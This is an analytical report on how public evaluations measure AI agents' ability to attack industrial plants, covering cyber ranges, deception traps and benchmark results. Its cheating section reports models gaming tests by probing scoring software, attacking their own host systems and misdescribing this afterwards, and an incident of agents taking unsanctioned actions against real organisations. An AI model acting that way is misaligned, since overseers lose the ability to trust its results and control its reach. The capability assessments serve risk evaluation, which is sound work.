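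The defenders also had large advantages. In the two bigger simulations, they had a 30-minute head start, administrators' passwords and full documentation of the network. Real defenders should know their networks better than an intruder, but many plant owners don't have such complete records, and an intruder may arrive long before anyone starts looking.

Much of the protection came from blocking the attacker's way in beforehand, so it is weak evidence of whether the attacker could hide. In the 30-computer network, the defenders that stopped the attacker completely did so by making every server unreachable. The score counted captured flags but didn't measure whether the servers remained usable. At a power station, a defender that cut off every server might itself cause an outage.

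The healthcare and government simulation is better evidence about concealment. The Opus 4.6 defender picked up thousands of alerts within 32 minutes of the attack starting, and had shut the attacker out 16 minutes later. The attacker spent about six more hours trying to get around the blocks but failed. In the simulated company, the defender also detected and blocked the attacker, but it had left the monitoring system poorly protected, and the attacker used that system to regain access. These results show that both outcomes are possible, but one run per defender is too few to estimate how often they occur.

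Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues argue that tests with AI on both sides will stay difficult for longer, since better models improve attackers and defenders together. This is a good reason to design tests that way, but a weaker one to expect attackers and defenders to stay balanced in real plants, where attackers can adopt a new model at once and owners may need months to approve new software near their controllers.

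### Deceiving the attacker

Defenders can use deception too. Booz Allen tested whether false passwords, decoy services and planted files would mislead attacking agents, and Sant-Miller describes the tests in *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries* (the company writes "SI" for AI). The testers used several models and harnesses and gave each attack two hours. The strongest combination of traps and automatic responses cut attackers' success by more than 95% compared with the same environment without deception. Techniques that disrupted the models' reasoning affected more than two thirds of the attackers' decisions. In live tests, the defenders triggered containment within seconds of an agent touching a trap.

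An agent exploring a falsified network, like an operator watching a falsified screen, acts on information that an opponent controls. Both could do better by checking that information against another source. Future agents may learn to do this, so the traps that worked in Booz Allen's tests may stop working.

The two-hour limit also favours the defence, because an agent that would have succeeded in the third hour counts as a failure. The 95% cut is hard to interpret because Sant-Miller gives neither the number of runs nor the success rate without deception. It could be a fall from 80% to 4% or from 20% to 1%. The article also introduces a Booz Allen product based on the same methods. Deception is still a promising defence for plants, since operators can place a decoy beside a fragile controller without altering the controller. It offers little protection to a utility whose real controllers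 are open to the internet, because an attacker may reach them without ever encountering the decoy.

*Stinging the Swarm* (2026) studies deception in an industrial setting, using 2,400 attacking agents and a decoy controller. A small model diverts visitors it classifies as hostile to a second decoy, which is designed to draw out their instructions. The researchers divided the agents into four equal groups and told some of them, with increasing insistence, to keep their instructions secret. The study therefore covers agents concealing their instructions, and it includes no operator whom they could mislead about a process. All the agents ran on a version of Llama 3.3, an old model by current standards, with its safety refusals removed.

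### The missing test of deceiving operators

No public evaluation appears to measure whether an AI agent can hide the true state of a process from its operators. As with payload design, the lack of public evaluations is not evidence that agents would fail.

*PLCBench* has most of the equipment needed to test concealment from operators, but it does not score it. Zhou and colleagues award six flags, from discovering the controller to sustaining a physical effect, and none for keeping operators unaware of that effect. The simulation keeps an independent record of the physical process, and the scoring program uses that record instead of the agent's statements or the status display the agent sees.

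*NRT-Bench* (2026) includes operators, but they are AI agents too. Five of them run a simulated plant together while an outside attacker sends them messages. Such a test can show whether an attacker's messages mislead AI operators, but not whether false readings would deceive experienced people. A simple console stands in for human approval of high-impact actions, and the paper says it isn't meant to model a full human operator.

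A direct test of concealment would need experienced operators who know the plant. They could run a simulation of it through ordinary shifts, some with real faults and some with false readings, while testers timed how long they took to notice. The testers would have to hide the purpose of the exercise until afterwards, because operators who expected deception would be unusually suspicious. The result would also depend on the crew, since one tired operator on a night shift might accept a reading that a full day shift would question.

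## What tests of whole attacks measure

An agent that maps networks well and writes good exploits might still fail at an attack that requires both, because it loses track of its own work or can't recover from a surprise. Testers look for such failures in cyber ranges.

### What a range adds to separate tasks

In a range, an agent has to keep track of which passwords it has found and where they work, choose which computer to try next, and notice when a step that seemed to succeed actually failed.

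Small error rates also add up. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. With no second chances, it would finish

0.95³² ≈ 19% of its attempts.

If it noticed and repaired half of its mistakes, it would get 97.5% of the steps right and finish

0.975³² ≈ 44% of its attempts.

These success rates are invented, and the steps of a real attack aren't equally hard, but the example shows why recovering from a failed step matters much more in a long attack than in a short puzzle.

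AISI built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first completions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, so a model could do well on hard separate tasks and still fail most attempts at a whole attack.

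### Cooling Tower

Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial range, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April, but AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking OT, because it had got stuck on the IT sections of the range.

In any test that links steps in a chain, agents attempt the later steps only if they complete the early ones, so a failure is mostly evidence about the step where the agent stopped. Testers could start some attempts with the agent already inside the control network and score the industrial steps separately.

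In May, AISI published results for a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview. It completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI points out that later versions of the same model can be notably more capable, so a failed test can go out of date within weeks even if the model's name stays the same.

Three successes in ten is a rough measurement. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate is 30%, an attacker who could make five independent attempts without alerting the staff would succeed at least once

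1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% of the time.

AISI next tested an early version of Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic reproduced the findings in its July system card. Opus 5 captured at most three of Cooling Tower's five flags. It completed more steps on average than Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, but fewer than Mythos Preview, which was still the only model to have finished.

| Model and date of results | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
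|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Not completed |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May 2026 | 3 of 10 | No completion reported |
| Opus 5, early version, July 2026 | 8 of 10 | Not completed; three of five flags at best |

Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos Preview on the corporate network and worse on the industrial one. This is some evidence that the industrial range tests skills the corporate one doesn't, but luck could also explain the difference. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail ten attempts in a row about 11% of the time. AISI drew "no strong conclusion" about what Opus 5 could do against OT, which seems right.

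Opus 5's result appears to be the latest published for Cooling Tower. Anthropic's September system card for Mythos 5.1 reports four tests of finding or exploiting software flaws, but none on a cyber range. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have since found a way through Zero Energy, the AISI network without a planted route, but that is a different test from Cooling Tower. The best current models may well outperform every published result on Cooling Tower.

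### What a completed range supports

AISI concluded from the results on The Last Ones that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access. AISI has not drawn an equivalent conclusion about industrial plants from Cooling Tower. But the three completions show that a model can get through IT systems into a simulated industrial system and finish an attack there, which is much more than the April result showed.

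AISI made the attack easier. It gave the agent an objective and access to the network. It also planted weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and arranged them into a route to the goal. The range recorded suspicious activity, but nobody responded to it, and the agent was not penalized for triggering alerts.

Starting with access is probably the least important of these advantages for judging the risk to plants. The intruders in Ukraine got in with phishing emails, and owners of exposed controllers had left them open to anyone. The lack of defenders in the tests is also more realistic than it sounds, because a small waterworks may have nobody watching its network at night. A large power company probably has people watching, and AISI's results provide little evidence about whether an agent could get past them.

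The planted route matters more, because an agent in a range can keep looking for a way through that must exist, whereas a real network may have none. In Booz Allen's tests of 18 models, every model scored close to the maximum on a planted flaw, but all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen's report also states that Mythos understood the real flaw well enough to exploit it, but doesn't explain how that fits with a score of zero. GPT-6 Astra has since found and exploited unknown flaws in real products, so the difference in performance between planted and real flaws has probably narrowed.

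AISI has begun to add protections to its ranges. Doing Life resembles The Last Ones but has antivirus software on every computer, disables old protocols and requires signed network traffic. These protections made the attack harder, and no model had completed it by July, but AISI reports that Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23 and the two Mythos models reached step 21. Doing Life still has no defenders who respond to the attack.

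It is harder to tell how much Cooling Tower tests an agent's knowledge of a physical process. AISI gives "disrupting equipment" as an example of a goal in its ranges. An agent could do this by stopping a controller without knowing what the connected machine does, or it might need to predict how the process would respond. The published results include counts of steps, flags and completions, but no separate score for understanding the process. A completion is therefore good evidence that an agent can exploit systems across the boundary between IT and OT, but weak evidence that it can engineer a payload.

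AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per attempt also makes models look less capable than they are. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a run of that length at roughly $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. With a few thousand dollars, an attacker could pay for a much longer run or dozens of attempts.

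One exercise suggests that models' skills carry over to some extent to systems outside the ranges. UK AISI reports that its staff spent two weeks using frontier models to look for configuration errors in a test version of its own research platform, and that they found and fixed several that nobody had planted. Because staff took part in the search, the exercise doesn't show what models can do without expert help.

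### Cheating

An agent can also get a flag without doing the work the flag is supposed to prove. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or leaving its permitted scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. Every model AISI checked had tried to cheat in cyber evaluations without being prompted. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target (including the ones they were running on), and probed the scoring software for answers.

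AISI checked a language model against examples of cheating that people had identified, then used it to review the records of the agents' reasoning and actions. The model probably missed some attempts to cheat, so AISI treats the measured rates as minimums. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more, and AISI suspects that training methods matter more than ability.

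When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. In one case, AISI had set up a task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

These attempts don't invalidate the range results. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes a score, and to the best of its knowledge none of its published results includes a successful cheat. But reviewers can rule out only the cheating they recognise, and recognising it will get harder as models find subtler methods. According to AISI, cheating significantly affected an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another tester.

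Whether cheating in a test is evidence of risk to plants depends on how the agent cheats. Finding the solution online isn't useful evidence, because nobody has published a solution for attacking a particular waterworks. But breaking into a neighbouring system is a skill that real attackers use, and Stuxnet probably reached Natanz through contractors. AISI is right to reject such a run as a measure of the skill it is testing, though the run may be decent evidence that an agent can break into neighbouring systems.

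A week after AISI published these findings, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents in a routine cyber evaluation took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters, conditions that most users of the public models don't have. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches its targets through software or services they rely on. An industrial range needs particularly strict isolation because an agent that left it could do physical harm.

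### The harness can change the ranking

In Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index, each model entered commands one at a time on an attacking computer, with no supporting software. Half the score came from finding flaws in compiled programs, and half from progress through a defended corporate network. Booz Allen graded that progress from network traffic and security logs, so a model's own claims of success did not affect its score.

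Claude Mythos scored 80, the highest of the 18 models. Grok-4.5 scored 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13. Booz Allen then gave Sonnet 5 a harness that connected it to hacking tools and kept it working on the task, and it rivalled Mythos, according to The Next Web.

The Next Web describes software closing a 67-point gap, but it gives no score for Sonnet 5 with the harness and doesn't report how far Mythos would have got with the same harness. Booz Allen's result shows that ranking models without a harness can badly mislead anyone who wants to know which ones are dangerous, but it doesn't show that all models become equal with a good harness.

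AISI also uses a simple harness, so Opus 5's failure to complete Cooling Tower applies only to the model with that harness, and it might succeed with a better one. A completion is stronger evidence, because later tests with a better harness can't overturn it. Lists of models that have not completed a range are therefore provisional.

A harness also contains some of its makers' expertise. If they chose the right tools and wrote instructions for recovering from common errors, the model needs less skill. The result is no less worrying, because one expert can write a harness that many novices use. For industrial attacks, the expert would also need to know about controllers and possibly about the plant.

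### CyScenarioBench

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a private benchmark that tests whole attacks in a more varied setting. It has three levels: single tasks, sequences of steps along one route, and full campaigns with several possible routes. Irregular starts from a real incident, works out the decisions the attackers faced, and draws them as an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes and what each requires. It then builds a new environment around that tree, so a model can't succeed by remembering a published solution.

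Some CyScenarioBench scenarios include simulated employees whose wariness varies with their jobs, recordings of meetings in which someone mentions a password, and monitoring tools that react to the agent. Most exploitation benchmarks don't test whether an agent can steal passwords from people, so CyScenarioBench may be a better guide to how an agent would have helped the attackers in Ukraine break in. Irregular acknowledges that no simulation fully reproduces real staff or defenders.

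Anthropic reported average success rates on nine of the challenges of 3.3% for Sonnet 5, 24.4% for Opus 4.8, 33.7% for Opus 5 and 47.0% for Mythos 5. Irregular later reported 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two sets of figures may not be comparable, because Irregular used ten scenarios and the companies may have used different harnesses.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, and for an attacker who can retry without being noticed, that matters more than its average. Liu and colleagues also found that agents' results in simulated company networks varied from run to run. The agents overlooked less obvious ways in and failed at long sequences of steps after a break-in. GPT-6 Astra's score suggests that the best models have become more dependable since then, though the tests were different.

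Nothing in Irregular's description of CyScenarioBench involves machinery. A high score suggests that an agent can run a long intrusion into an organisation, including one that owns a plant, but is not evidence that the agent could produce a specific effect on the plant's machinery.

### How soon others could have the same capability

Most of these scores come from closed models, which people can use only through services the developer controls. Those services normally have safeguards, but testers turn them off. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't monitor its users or withdraw it.

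In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5 from the previous November on the ranges. AISI puts less weight on the range results because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled on them because it lacked a hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

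The gap looked similar for the next strong open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated it jointly with AISI. They found that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts and reached step 17 on average. Opus 4.6, which came out five months before Kimi K3, had averaged 16 steps. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps.

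AISI warns that open-weight models may take longer to match Mythos Preview than a simple projection would suggest, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps. Such a projection would put an open-weight equal between August and November 2026, four to seven months after Mythos Preview was announced in April. CAISI's results support the warning. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not achieve full control of the target program in any of the 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average. There also appears to be no public report of an open-weight model completing Cooling Tower.

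Two other findings suggest a shorter delay. Open-weight models are cheap to run, so attackers could afford many more attempts. AISI estimates that a full range attempt costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. More attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, though, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did considerably worse than GLM-5.2. A better harness might also make up for a weaker model. The Next Web reports that Booz Allen has not tested open-weight models in optimised harnesses, but thinks fully capable combinations probably exist already.

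### Which stages the tests cover

In the table below, "measured directly" means the agent had to do the main work of a stage and its score depended on that work. "Measured in part" means the test covered only a piece of the stage, or the testers did some of the hardest work for the agent. "Not measured in public" means no published score covers the stage. Reconnaissance includes learning how the plant works, and concealment includes deceiving its operators, so a test on an office network can cover only part of either stage.

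| Evaluation | Reconnaissance | Exploitation | Payload engineering | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit tests in Anthropic's system cards | Not measured in public: testers choose and supply the target | Measured directly: agents build exploits for real software, though not for controllers | Not measured in public: no physical process | Not measured in public: no defenders or operators |
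| AISI's The Last Ones | Measured in part: agents explore a corporate network, with no plant | Measured directly: agents take over a network, starting from inside it | Not measured in public: no physical process | Not measured in public: alerts carry no penalty |
| AISI's Cooling Tower | Measured in part: agents explore the network, but no separate score covers knowledge of the process | Measured directly: agents cross from IT into a simulated industrial system | Measured in part: the attack ends in that system, but no separate score covers the design of an effect | Not measured in public: nobody responds to alerts, and no score covers deceiving operators |
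| Irregular's CyScenarioBench | Measured in part: agents gather information about an organisation, not a plant | Measured directly: agents carry out long intrusions, some involving simulated staff | Not measured in public: no physical process described | Measured in part: monitoring tools react, but there are no plant operators |
| *StealthBench* and Irregular's evasion tasks | Not measured in public: no plant to study | Measured in part: *StealthBench* includes breaking into web applications | Not measured in public: no physical process | Measured in part: agents hide from security tools or work discreetly, with no operators to deceive |
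| *CritBench* | Measured in part: agents interpret substation files and traffic that testers supply | Measured in part: some tasks use a live simulated device | Not measured in public: no working grid behind the device | Not measured in public: no score for avoiding notice |
| Frenos's planning test | Measured in part: models use information about targets but don't collect it | Measured in part: models plan an attack but don't carry it out | Not measured in public: no plan produced a physical effect | Not measured in public: no published score for avoiding notice |
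| *PLCBench* | Measured in part: agents identify variables, but testers describe the process | Measured in part: agents take control of real controllers, with no company network to cross | Measured in part: agents seek a given outcome in a simplified simulation | Not measured in public: no flag for deceiving operators |
| Booz Allen's OT laboratory | Measured in part: agents map unfamiliar equipment, not a working process | Measured directly: agents reach and control real devices | Measured in part: an agent moves a robotic arm but doesn't design damage | Not measured in public: defences flagged some activity, but no published score covers stealth |
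| Anthropic and PNNL's water plant | Not measured in public: testers supply a description of the attack | Measured in part: the agent repeats known steps with ready-made tools | Measured in part: the agent replays an attack on a model plant but doesn't design it | Not measured in public: no score for hiding from staff |
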